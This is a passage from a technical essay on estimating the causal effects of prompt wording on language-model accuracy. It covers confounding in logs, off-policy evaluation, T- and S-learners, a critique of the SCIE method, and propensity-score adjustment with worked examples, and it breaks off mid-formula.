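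The model version also affects both wording and correctness. Jahani, Manning and colleagues showed this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They randomly gave 1,893 people either DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which, and asked them to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, and they also wrote different prompts. When the experimenters ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from the new wording. An analyst who compared newer prompts with older ones in a log spanning both models would attribute the whole gain to wording unless they held the model fixed.

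Earlier failures also affect how users word their prompts. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. More than half of these turns contained feedback on the previous answer. The feedback was mostly negative, and one common form was rephrasing the request. Rephrased prompts are therefore concentrated on questions the model has just got wrong.

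When users rephrase only the questions a model got wrong, rephrasing can look harmful or helpful even if it has no effect. Suppose a model answers 500 questions correctly 90% of the time and another 500 correctly 30% of the time, whatever the wording. It gets 600 of the 1,000 right on the first attempt. Users rephrase the other 400, which are 50 of the easier questions and 350 of the harder ones, and the model now gets 45 + 105 = 150 of them right, or 37.5%. Rephrasing seems to lower accuracy by 22.5 points compared with all first attempts (60%), but to raise it by 37.5 points compared with the first attempts at the same 400 questions, which all failed.

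Logs without ratings also lack an outcome, and users' reactions are a poor substitute for correctness. Liu and colleagues found that the LMSYS prompts that drew praise were lower in quality than a random sample, partly because users praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Some analysts of user logs report associations rather than causal effects. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) matches conversations on the user's previous message, the length of the reply and several other features, then compares what users did next and presents the differences as adjusted associations. That seems right for most work on user logs, because matching on the length of a message does little to account for the writer's skill.

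### Optimizer histories

A prompt optimizer usually tests every revision on the same questions, so question difficulty can't favour one prompt over another within a run. However, past performance confounds the effect of each edit, because it influences both which edit the optimizer chooses and how much the next prompt can improve accuracy. The causal graph therefore has arrows from past performance to the edit and to the change in accuracy.

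*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* describes two forms of this problem that its data do not measure. Optimizers tend to insert instructions such as "make sure to" after a prompt has failed, which could make those edits look harmful. Prompts that reach later rounds have already done well and also collect extra features, which could make those features look useful. Chance can mislead too, because a prompt that scored badly through bad luck will tend to do better next time whatever the optimizer changes, just as the rephrased questions did.

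Optimizer histories have one advantage over user logs because it is easier to recover why a program changed a prompt than why a person did. If an optimizer saved everything it used to make each edit (scores, failed examples, and earlier attempts), few causes of its edits would be hidden from the analyst. In practice, the saved history often contains only the sequence of prompts and their accuracies.

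### Crossed benchmark runs

Chen and colleagues tested a model on 185 mathematics questions with each of 201 prompts, which gave 37,185 scored answers. Their visualization and data-analysis datasets also pair every question with every prompt. Question difficulty therefore has no effect on which prompt wording is used.

Chen and colleagues' complaint about confounding by query difficulty is fair for logs, but it doesn't apply to the grid they built, where they describe prompt assignment as "experimentally controlled". Correcting for this confounding therefore can't explain any advantage their method has over plain prediction on the grid.

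Wording features can still confound one another. Suppose a grid contains 10 clear instructions and 10 vague ones, and eight of the clear ones and two of the vague ones include a worked example. If a worked example adds 10 points and clarity adds nothing, the clear instructions will still score (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 points higher on average. This is the earlier bias formula, with the worked example in place of difficulty. Adding questions won't remove this bias, because the imbalance is among the instructions.

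In the graph, arrows now run from the writer to clarity and to the worked example, and the worked example affects correctness. A careful writer is likely both to write clearly and to include a worked example. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (2025) scored 969 collected prompts on 21 properties and found that many of the properties occur together. Generated prompts are just as prone to this. Chen and colleagues had a model write two variants of a starting prompt, then two variants of each of those, and so on, varying style, structure and tone together. Prompts on the same branch can inherit several features from a shared ancestor.

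A grid can separate the effect of wording from that of the task only if it includes several wordings of the same task. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) crossed prompts with models instead. It took 10,000 prompts, each answered by four models and rated by GPT-4, and tested whether 55 linguistic features of the prompts were related to the ratings. After adjustment for prompt length, 49 were. But each prompt posed its own task, so a feature such as the share of numerals may just be more common in requests that are harder to answer.

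### What "observational" means for prompt data

In statistics, a study is observational if the investigator did not assign the treatment. User logs qualify, and so do optimizer histories that researchers collect afterwards. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025), which is about choosing a model for each query, uses the word in this way. It contrasts observational datasets, which record the outcome only for the model a past system selected, with "full-feedback" datasets, which record an outcome for every model.

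Wang and colleagues also call their data observational, but they had a model write the instructions and then combined every instruction with every question, which is full feedback by the standard of *Causal LLM Routing*. The data are experimental for the effect of one exact instruction against another, but observational for the effect of a feature such as clarity or tone, because the writing model produced those features and nobody assigned them at random. An analyst who compares features therefore has the same problem as with the 20 instructions.

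The design also needs more model calls than a randomized experiment would, although the label suggests the opposite. Running all 90 instructions on every question takes 90 calls per question, while assigning each question one instruction at random takes one call but would give noisier estimates.

### Randomised assignment

When a random number generator chooses the wording, nothing else influences that choice. Randomisation adds little for benchmark questions, because each question can be asked with every wording. This crossed design is more precise because it compares each question with itself. Randomisation is most useful where each question can be asked only once, as with live users who rate an answer and move on.

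An experiment can also separate the effects of different prompt features if the experimenter randomises each feature independently. For example, if separate coin tosses decide whether a prompt is clear, whether it is polite and whether it includes a worked example, polite prompts are no more likely than others to include the example. Someone still has to write prompts for all eight combinations without changing anything else, so the difficulties with rewriting remain.

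Random assignment prevents confounding only for what the experimenter assigned. If users can edit the instruction, the wording that reaches the model again depends on the user, so the safe comparison is between the instructions as assigned. Conversations raise the same issue. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of being placed in a type of conversation, which randomisation identifies, from the effect of the conversation that follows. People help steer the conversation, so those who end up in a long or friendly one differ from those who don't.

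### Reusing logged prompts

A company with a large log can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how a new rule for choosing prompts would have performed, without trying it on customers. Such a rule, called a policy, gives each prompt a probability in each context, and the analyst evaluates one policy with data collected under another. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to prompts. In its setup, a system picks a prompt a with probability π₀(a | x), where the context x is the user and the query, and receives a reward r, such as a click, for that prompt alone.

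The standard estimate of the value of a new policy π is a weighted average of the logged rewards,

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

In the log of easy and hard questions, easy questions received the instruction with probability 0.2 and hard ones with probability 0.8. To evaluate "always use the instruction", the analyst gives each easy question that had it a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each hard one a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimated accuracy is (95 × 5 + 240 × 1.25)/1,000 = 77.5%. For "never use it", the same method gives (360 × 1.25 + 50 × 5)/1,000 = 70%. The difference is +7.5 points, as found before. The analyst can also use the log to evaluate mixed rules. For example, using the instruction only on hard questions would give an accuracy of (360 × 1.25 + 240 × 1.25)/1,000 = 75%.

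Unmeasured confounding is easier to rule out when software, rather than a user, picks the prompt. The software's choice can depend only on its inputs and a random draw, so there is no unmeasured confounding if the company logs all the inputs. Overlap is then the main worry, because a program that always picks the same prompt for the same query provides no comparison. Randomness in the model's own text doesn't necessarily help. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues point out in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) that such randomness is often local, meaning the system produces variations on one approach and rarely tries a different one.

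Even with overlap, the weights become too large to work with as the number of prompts grows. With K equally likely prompts, weighting turns a reward between 0 and 1 into one between 0 and K, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes. If 1,000 prompts share 50,000 records evenly, each prompt has 50 records, each with a weight of 1,000.

Kiyohara and colleagues reduce the weights by comparing generated sentences instead of prompts. Different prompts often lead to similar sentences, so a click on one sentence is informative about every prompt likely to produce something close to it. Counting more distant sentences as similar makes the estimate steadier but more biased. In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, their method did better with 500 records than the other methods did with 8,000. In a test on film descriptions written by a language model, its average improvement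 was about five times theirs. But a trained model supplied the rewards in that test, and the prompts were words related to "movie", "genre" and "culture", so the result isn't evidence about longer instructions or real audiences.

Schweisthal and colleagues don't need logged prompts. Their method sorts past texts into a few types, learns which type works best in each context, and then samples from the old system until it produces a text of the chosen type. Using a few broad types makes overlap more plausible but doesn't address unmeasured confounding, which they assume is absent.

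A change of model brings a related problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) evaluates a new model using human ratings of an old model's answers. The obvious weight for each rating is the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is a product over every token (a word or part of a word), so if the new model makes each token of a 200-token answer just 10% less likely, the weight is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. *OTROPE* therefore gives more weight to old answers that are similar in meaning to the new model's answers.

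None of these methods can evaluate a prompt unlike anything in the log without extrapolating. Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* that standard methods never learn to select new actions, because the log has no data on them. Ranking options that perform almost equally well is also hard. *Beyond IPS* (2026) used logs from an advertising system to compare candidate policies. The estimated winner led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 random subsamples. The paper recommends a live randomised test for such cases.

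When users chose for reasons that nobody recorded, reweighting the log can't remove the resulting bias, but a small experiment may. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this problem for users who choose between models. In their causal graph, a hidden user state affects both the choice of model and the rating, while the model affects the rating only through its output. They rerun each model on stored contexts to see what it would have written, and use a small randomised experiment to learn how people rate such outputs. Together these identify the average rating each model would receive, provided that the outputs resemble those in the experiment and that each exchange is a single round. The large log isn't needed for identification, and it reduces error only in some settings.

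The same argument should apply to a hidden instruction that a company adds to its users' questions. If the outcome is accuracy and the questions have known answers, an answer key replaces the human raters, so rerunning the stored questions with each wording is enough.

### What to record

The most useful details to record are the probability with which the system chose each prompt and the inputs it used to make that choice. These are easy to save at the time but often impossible to recover later. An analyst can estimate missing probabilities, but only from the variables in the log. Prompts that people wrote freely have no known probability to record.

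Every record should include the exact model version, since wording and accuracy both change with it. It should also include the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the model's word choice varies. These settings are part of what defines a potential outcome, because the chance of a correct answer under a given wording can differ between temperature 0 and the 0.8 that Chen and colleagues used. Earlier turns should be recorded too, because without them a first attempt looks the same as a rewrite after a failure.

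Finally, the record should contain the text that the model received. By default, the DALL-E 3 service that Jahani and colleagues used passed each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it without telling the user. In the group where this rewriting was left on, it reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over the older model by 58%. A log of what those users typed would have linked their scores to prompts that the image model never received.

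## Estimating the effects of wording features by outcome regression

When the only covariate is whether a question is easy or hard, an analyst can adjust for it with a small table of average scores. Most records have too many covariates for that. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of question, and many of them will occur with only one of the two wordings, or not at all. Outcome regression deals with these gaps by fitting a model that predicts the score from the wording and the covariates, then using its predictions in place of the table's averages.

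In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) call such methods meta-learners because they turn any ordinary prediction method (the "base learner") into an estimator of treatment effects. The two simplest are the T-learner and the S-learner.

### The T-learner and the S-learner

The T-learner fits two models, hence the T. The first, μ̂₁(x), estimates E[Y | T = 1, X = x] from the treated units alone. The second, μ̂₀(x), estimates E[Y | T = 0, X = x] from the controls alone. The estimated effect for units with characteristics x is

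τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x),

and the mean of τ̂(x) over all units, treated and untreated, is the estimated ATE. For the log in which users added an instruction mostly to hard questions, this takes two lines:

Easy: 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Hard: 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

ATE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, or +7.5 points.

The S-learner fits a single model, μ̂(x, t), to all the data, with the treatment as one more input. It then predicts each unit's score twice, once with the treatment switched on and once with it off:

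τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

The estimated effects depend heavily on the base learner. A linear regression of the score on the instruction and on difficulty has one coefficient for the instruction, so it assigns the same effect to every question. On this log that coefficient is 7.5 points, which is correct on average but wrong for both kinds of question. As *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) explains, a linear S-learner needs interaction terms between treatment and covariates before its effects can vary. Adding an interaction between the instruction and difficulty recovers the two effects of 5 and 10 points.

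A decision tree can do worse. Suppose it can split only once. Splitting by difficulty gives groups with 91% and 58% accuracy, while splitting by instruction gives groups with 82% and 67%, so the tree splits by difficulty. Its predictions then don't depend on the instruction, and the S-learner's estimate of the effect is exactly zero. Real trees make many splits, but Künzel and colleagues warn that a base learner that gives the treatment no special role may still drop it, which biases the estimate towards zero. This bias is an advantage when most effects are zero.

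The T-learner can't drop the treatment, but each of its two models learns from only part of the data, and errors in either model can look like treatment effects. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated units, many controls and an effect that is the same for everyone. With so few treated units, it is sensible to fit them with a straight line and the controls with a more detailed, stepped curve, but the difference between the two fits then has steps even though the true effect is constant. Each method they compared performed best in some of their simulations.

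Nobody observes the true effects in real data, so *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) recommends using simulations to help choose a learner. *CausalNLP* (Maiya, 2021) ran one for text, using real Amazon reviews and simulated clicks. The simulation was built so that a positive review raised the click rate by 15.88 points. The raw comparison gave 7.72, an S-learner based on logistic regression gave 14.26, and a T-learner based on decision trees gave 12.90. Adjustment removed most of the error, but the simulated confounders included product type, which is easy to infer from the words of a review. Confounders may be harder to infer from the words of a prompt.

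### How SCIE works

Wang and colleagues released SCIE in December 2024 and published it at AAAI in 2025. It uses a T-learner to estimate the effects of wording features, then has a language model use the estimates to write a better instruction. The procedure for GSM8K, starting from the instruction "Let's think step by step", is as follows.

1. A language model writes 9 variants of the starting instruction, which makes 10 instructions.
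2. The model lists the features of these instructions that could affect accuracy. It came up with 8: directness, clarity, conciseness, actionability, tone, structure, specification of detail level, and emphasis on process.
3. For each instruction and each feature, the model writes a counterfactual version that changes the feature. These 80 versions and the 10 originals make 90.
4. The model scores all 90 versions on all 8 features.
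5. The researchers draw 5 questions at random from the training set, and a model answers each question with each version, which gives 450 scored answers.
6. The T-learner estimates the effect of each feature in turn.
7. The model writes a new instruction that emphasises the features with positive estimates.

In step 6, each feature i in turn is the treatment and the other seven are the covariates, which gives an estimate, ATEᵢ, of its effect.

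To estimate the effect of clarity, the analyst converts the clarity scores to 1 or 0, fits one model of correctness to the clear versions and another to the unclear ones, and averages the difference between their predictions. If the conversion splits the versions evenly, each model is fitted to data from 45 instructions and the same five questions.

On GSM8K, clarity had the largest positive estimate, and the estimate for tone was also positive. The new instruction began with "Ensure clarity and maintain a positive, engaging tone", followed by a request for methodical, step-by-step reasoning in precise language.

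Collecting the 450 answers takes few resources, as Wang and colleagues intended. They also wanted the result to be interpretable, so that a person could see which features the new instruction relied on.

### Results on older models

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with "Let's think step by step" and with the instruction that SCIE produced.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
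|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.5 → 77.3 | 92.4 → 92.5 |
| MultiArith | 93.8 → 95.2 | 95.5 → 96.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.5 → 71.1 | 76.5 → 79.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.7 → 72.0 | 66.9 → 70.1 |
| Coin Flip | 76.8 → 78.2 | 83.3 → 84.0 |
| Last Letters | 86.5 → 87.6 | 88.0 → 88.8 |
| Boolean Expressions | 78.4 → 79.6 | 98.4 → 97.7 |
| Causal Judgement | 55.5 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 65.9 |
| Date Understanding | 71.8 → 71.0 | 84.5 → 82.6 |
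| DisambiguationQA | 61.2 → 61.6 | 48.2 → 55.5 |

Accuracy rose on nine of the ten tasks for GPT-3.5 Turbo and on eight for GPT-4o mini. The average change was about 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.5 for GPT-4o mini, and several changes are small enough to be sampling error. On Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.3% on GSM8K and fell from 89.4% to 88.1% on Boolean Expressions.

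The largest gain was 7.3 points, on DisambiguationQA. Wang and colleagues looked at the answers and found that GPT-4o mini chose "Ambiguous" very often because it applied a strict standard for what counts as unambiguous. An instruction could therefore raise the score just by making the model choose that option less.

These are all old models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most room to improve, and later models have much less room on the arithmetic tasks. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, starting accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith averaged 97%.

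Wang and colleagues also compared SCIE with OPRO, a 2023 method in which a language model proposes new prompts based on how earlier ones scored. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo, SCIE's instruction scored 78.6% and OPRO's scored 77.7%. But the same SCIE instruction scored 77.3% in the main experiment. The only reported difference is that the main experiment used two calls to the model, one for the reasoning and one for the final answer, while the comparison with OPRO put the instruction after the question. This 1.3-point difference between procedures is larger than SCIE's 0.9-point lead over OPRO.

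### Reusing effects on other tasks

Estimating effects once and using them on many tasks would further reduce the work the method requires. Wang and colleagues borrow a scheme from database design in which related objects inherit properties from a common class. Here the class is a list of features that helped or hurt on one task. For a new task, the language model uses the list to write a suitable instruction, without any new data.

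They used the effects of clarity and tone estimated on GSM8K to choose an instruction, which scored 77.9% on a random 70% of GSM8K. This barely tests transfer to a new task, and they note that the instruction's slight advantage over the full method may come from which questions were sampled. On MultiArith, the instruction based on inherited effects scored 94.3%, compared with 93.8% for the starting instruction and 95.2% using SCIE's own estimates. They report that GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B solved "several more" of 30 difficult mathematics problems with an inherited instruction.

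The inherited effects probably did not produce these gains. The instruction written from clarity and tone specifies a clear, step-by-step solution without introductory or concluding remarks. Nothing in it is recognisably about a positive tone, and the ban on remarks comes from neither feature. The features that worked also differed between the two arithmetic tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran the full method on MultiArith, directness, level of detail and urgency stood out.

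Later evidence on clarity weakly suggests the opposite. On arithmetic tasks in *Why Prompt Optimization Works*, revisions that raised clarity had accuracy gains 6.0 points lower than those of other revisions. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 60 comparisons, and because accuracy started at 97%, revisions could lower it far more than they could raise it. Still, the result offers little support for assuming that clarity's benefit for GPT-3.5 Turbo extends to newer models.

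### Independent features can still be confounded

Wang and colleagues design their generated data to meet the three causal assumptions. They require the listed features to be independent of each other, and count this as ignorability. They require detailed descriptions of the features to ensure consistency, and write a counterfactual version for every feature to ensure positivity.

The first of these is a mistake. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), the survey that Wang and colleagues cite for the assumptions, defines ignorability as a relation between the treatment and the potential outcomes, not between one feature and another. Even if clarity and tone were independent, every clear version might also include an instruction to check the arithmetic, and adjusting for tone would not remove the confounding from that instruction.

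The method can work even when the features are correlated. If clear versions tend to be friendlier, the T-learner can adjust for tone as long as tone is on the list. If the listed features were independent and nothing else mattered, the raw difference in accuracy between clear and unclear versions would already be a sound estimate of clarity's effect, and a T-learner would be unnecessary. The list does have to be complete, because, as Feder and colleagues say of texts as treatments in general, the analyst has to measure and adjust for every property of the text that confounds the effect. This also requires being able to separate those properties from the treatment.

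Chen and colleagues adjust for the properties of the questions in Causal Prompt Optimization, but SCIE does not. This is a smaller worry. SCIE tests every version on the same five questions, so omitting their properties adds noise but does not cause confounding.

The counterfactual versions introduce unlisted changes. In the diagram that explains the method, the instructions include "Solve the problem step by step and provide the final answer." and the counterfactual versions include "Solve the problem all at once and provide the final answer directly." Whichever feature the second was meant to alter, it also reverses the request for step-by-step reasoning, which Kojima and colleagues had found to raise arithmetic accuracy by tens of points. A T-learner would attribute much of that effect to whichever feature the scores happened to track.

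Overlap is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues plot the scores for structure and for detail separately, compare direct with indirect versions, and conclude that the distributions are similar enough. But the T-learner requires both direct and indirect versions at each combination of the other features, which separate plots can't show. Suppose every direct version is either both structured and detailed or neither, and every indirect version is only one of the two. Half of each group could then be structured and half detailed, so the distributions would match in both plots, but no combination would have both direct and indirect versions. Eight yes-or-no features have 256 combinations, and there are only 90 versions, so most of the comparisons must depend on the regression's assumptions about combinations that don't appear in the data.

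They also tried adjusting by propensity score matching, which pairs treated and untreated versions that were about equally likely to be treated and discards those without a partner. It led to poorer results, and they dropped it because it left too little data. With 90 versions, this is a reasonable concern. However, matching may discard a lot because many versions have no close counterpart. In that case, the shortage of data results from poor overlap, and the unmatched analysis has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If "poorer" means that the final instruction scored lower, that is a reason to prefer the other instruction, but it is little evidence of which estimate was less biased.

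### Averaging effects and adding them up

After estimating the eight effects, Wang and colleagues define an overall effect as their mean,

ATE(overall) = (1/n) Σᵢ ATEᵢ,

and ask the language model for an instruction that maximises it. It's hard to see what this could mean. Each ATEᵢ is a single number calculated from the 450 answers, and writing another instruction doesn't change it. The mean also depends on which features are on the list. If eight features have an average effect of 4.5 points, adding a ninth with no effect lowers the overall figure to 4.0, although every instruction is exactly as good as before.

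A more natural target is the accuracy of the new instruction, which requires knowing what happens when several features change together. If effects simply add, switching on all eight gives the sum of the eight effects, or eight times the mean. They may well not add. In an invented case, four kinds of instruction are equally common:

| | Not detailed | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 70% | 80% |
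| Clear | 80% | 74% |

Clarity raises accuracy by 10 points when instructions lack detail and lowers it by 6 points when they have it, so its average effect is +2 points. By symmetry, the average effect of detail is also +2 points. Adding both features raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, but adding only one raises it to 80%. A writer who adds both because their average effects are positive would therefore get accuracy 6 points lower than by adding only one.

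Wang and colleagues justify the average by saying that the features are independent, and later cite a "consistency assumption" that the features affect outcomes independently. That is an assumption of no interaction, and it doesn't follow from consistency or from independent features. In the invented case, clarity and detail are independent, since all four combinations are equally common. Reber and colleagues need a similar assumption for double rewriting, and state it as a condition of their theorem.

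SCIE's own results suggest a problem here. On Causal Judgement, the estimated effects were 22.8 points for specificity, 21.2 for clarity and 18.8 for sequential structure. If these effects added up, an instruction with all three features would gain 62.8 points, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 55.5% to 118.3%. The instruction written to stress all three gained 3.8 points on that model and 2.2 on GPT-4o mini.

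The control may be part of the explanation. Each estimate compares versions that score high on a feature with versions that score low, including some the model wrote to score low. The final test compares the new instruction with "Let's think step by step", which may already have had most of the sequential structure that would help. With only five questions, chance may also have inflated the largest estimates. Wang and colleagues read this task as a success because it had both unusually large estimates and one of the larger gains. The task's high rank on both measures fits their account, but the sizes of the estimates and the gain do not.

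### What a positive average implies for single questions

To justify using these estimates to improve an instruction, Wang and colleagues argue that if ATEᵢ is positive, then by the law of large numbers an individual case is more likely to have Y(1) above Y(0), so raising the feature should help. This is partly correct, though it doesn't depend on the law of large numbers. With right-or-wrong scoring, the ATE is the share of cases helped minus the share harmed, so a positive ATE means that the feature helps more cases than it harms, but not necessarily that it helps most cases. If a clearer wording corrects 6% of answers, spoils 4% and leaves 90% as they were, the ATE is +2 percentage points, and the chance that it helps any given case is 6%.

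With partial credit, a wording can raise the average score and still harm most answers. If one answer gains a full point and three others each lose 0.2, the average effect is +0.1.

The argument is also wrong that the individual effect grows when the feature goes from 0 to 1. That effect is Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between the scores under the two settings, so it is the same whichever setting is in use. Changing the feature may raise the score. A company that wants one instruction for a whole set of questions can still reasonably favour features with positive average effects, but it can't use those averages to identify which questions will benefit.

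### The language model as estimator

In SCIE, the language model does the estimation itself, which Wang and colleagues present as drawing out its ability to reason about causes. When asked for an ATE from a table of data, ordinary models tended to describe the method or write code without giving an answer. The researchers therefore connected the model to Open Interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes. They also gave it the T-learner code and the correct estimates for four of the eight features, and asked it to estimate all eight.

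The model's answers matched the T-learner's exactly, including the four it had not been given. The paper concludes that the model had "fully mastered" the estimator, but running the same code on the same data should give the same numbers. The match shows that the model could use the tool correctly, and the answers would have matched even if the estimates were badly confounded.

The agreement with an S-learner is slightly more informative. The S-learner's estimates differed a little but followed the same pattern, so the results don't depend much on which of the two methods is used. However, both adjust for the same seven features and would share any bias from an omitted property.

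Wang and colleagues involve the model because they think it must understand how the effects were calculated in order to write an instruction that exploits them. An easy check would be to give a model only the eight numbers and see whether it writes a worse instruction. Their reuse experiments come close to this check, since the model there wrote from a bare list of helpful features without estimating anything. They accept that the model doesn't need to do the estimation in that setting.

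### The missing control

The main experiment compares SCIE's instruction with the one it started from. The new instruction is longer, was written by a strong model asked to improve the prompt, and uses the estimated effects. Only the use of the estimated effects is specific to SCIE. A fair control would be an instruction of the same length, written by the same model, with the eight estimates shuffled at random among the features. Averaging over several such instructions would show how much of the 1.8 points on GSM8K comes from rewriting alone. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a control.

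The closest test of a rewrite that ignores the estimated effects is an experiment that left out the counterfactual versions. The model wrote the same number of ordinary instructions instead, and every other step stayed the same. The T-learner and S-learner then disagreed, and the final instruction did worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo than the one it started from. This is evidence against the idea that any rewrite by a capable model will help. But the final instruction was still based on estimated effects, with breaking tasks down "physically" ranked highest, so the experiment doesn't show how a rewrite that ignores them would perform. It also tested only one final instruction, and a second run might have produced a better one.

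The counterfactual versions also lack a control for changes the model may make beyond the intended feature. Double rewriting, as Reber and colleagues propose, would add only another 80 versions and 400 answers for each task, but the estimate for clarity would still include the effect of added or deleted detail.

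## Adjusting for how prompts were chosen with propensity scores

Propensity methods model which questions receive which wording, rather than modeling the score as outcome regression does. They suit logged data, because an analyst may know more about how users or software choose prompts than about what makes an answer correct.

### One number in place of many covariates

Among questions whose propensity score e(X), the chance of receiving the treatment prompt, is 0.3, some may be long history questions and others short algebra questions. But 30% of each kind received the treatment prompt, so the treated and untreated questions contain the same mix of kinds. Therefore, if ignorability holds given the covariates, it also holds given the score alone. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, this means adjusting for one number instead of 1,024 kinds of question. *The performance of different propensity-score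 methods for estimating differences in proportions* credits this result to Rosenbaum and Rubin, who also proposed stratifying and matching on the score. Rosenbaum later added weighting.

Analysts usually estimate the propensity score with logistic regression. Shiba and Kawahara (2021), in *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, point out that propensity methods adjust only for measured confounders, just as outcome regression does. Propensity methods differ mainly in requiring a correct model of the treatment rather than of the outcome.

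The log of 1,000 questions illustrates the three methods. In this log, users add an instruction mostly to hard questions, so the propensity is 0.2 for easy questions and 0.8 for hard ones. The raw difference in accuracy is −15 points, but the true average effect is +7.5 points.

Stratification groups questions with similar scores, takes the difference in accuracy within each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. This log has only two scores, so the groups are the easy and the hard questions, and the estimate is 7.5 points. When scores vary continuously, analysts often use five groups of equal size. According to *Causal inference with large‑scale assessments in education from a Bayesian perspective*, five groups remove about 90% of the bias if there is no hidden confounding.

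Matching pairs each treated question with an untreated one that has a similar score. The log has 400 treated hard questions but only 100 untreated ones. If each untreated question can be matched only once, 100 easy pairs and 100 hard pairs remain, and the average difference is again 7.5 points. If untreated questions can be reused, every treated question has a match and the average is (100 × 5 + 400 × 10)/500 = 9 points. Both figures are valid, but only the second is the effect among the questions that received the instruction. Shiba and Kawahara warn that dropping unmatched cases changes the population that an estimate describes, which is easy to overlook when software drops them automatically.

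Weighting keeps every question but counts some more than others. *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in the notation used so far is

ATE ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ { TᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) }.

The formula works because a share e(X) of the questions with covariates X received the treatment. Under ignorability, the average of T·Y over all questions with those covariates is therefore e(X) · E[Y(1) | X]. Dividing by e(X) gives E[Y(1) | X], the average score they would get if all of them received the treatment. The second term gives E[Y(0) | X], their average score under the control, in the same way.

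| | Questions | Weight | Weighted questions | Weighted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the instruction | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 475 |
| Hard, with the instruction | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 300 |
| Easy, without it | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 450 |
| Hard, without it | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 250 |

After weighting, both groups are half easy and half hard, and their accuracies are 77.5% and 70%. The off-policy evaluation of this log used the same weights and produced the same accuracies.

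The estimate becomes unstable when a propensity is close to 0 or 1. If only one of the 500 easy questions had received the instruction, it would have a weight of 500, and the estimated accuracy would move by 50 points depending on whether the model got that one question right. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping introduces some bias.

Even moderate weights may correct very little if the covariates miss most of what drives the selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where the true rate of faithfulness (whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer) was known. The rate was 50.7% over all problems but about 7 points higher among those the model had answered correctly. Weighting the correctly answered problems by the inverse probability of a correct answer, estimated from the number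 of reasoning steps, gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the gap. A more flexible estimate of the probability removed 34%. This example involves selecting answers rather than prompts, but the weights work in the same way.

Shiba and Kawahara advise including variables that affect the outcome in a propensity model, preferably ones measured before the treatment. They advise leaving out variables that affect only the treatment, because these make the estimate noisier without reducing bias. For example, if an app shows its "think step by step" button only in a new screen layout, the layout predicts the wording very well but is of no use as a covariate. The model should be judged by whether the treated and untreated groups have similar covariates after matching or weighting, not by how accurately it predicts treatment.

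### Galeras and the raw means

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues applied all three methods to prompts in their 2023 Galeras study. ChatGPT had to complete Python functions from public code repositories. The control prompt asked it to complete the function. The first treatment also asked it to return only code. The second treatment used two messages. The first message contained the function's name, partial code and docstring, and the other asked ChatGPT to remove comments and optimize the code. The outcome was the textual similarity between ChatGPT's code and the original function, based on Levenshtein distance.

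| | Mean similarity | Raw difference from control | Stratification and weighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.40 | | | |
| First treatment | 0.35 | −5 points | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Second treatment | 0.43 | +3 points | +3.3 | +6.9 |

The headline effects, −5.1 and +3.3, are almost the same as the differences between the raw means. This is expected if every function was paired with every prompt, and the design strongly suggests that it was. The study uses one set of about 2,900 functions, and Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues say they observed outcomes under both treatments and the control.

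In data like these there is nothing for a propensity score to correct. When an analyst compares two prompts, each function appears once with each, so its propensity is 1/2 whatever its length or complexity. With m functions there are n = 2m records, and the weighting formula becomes

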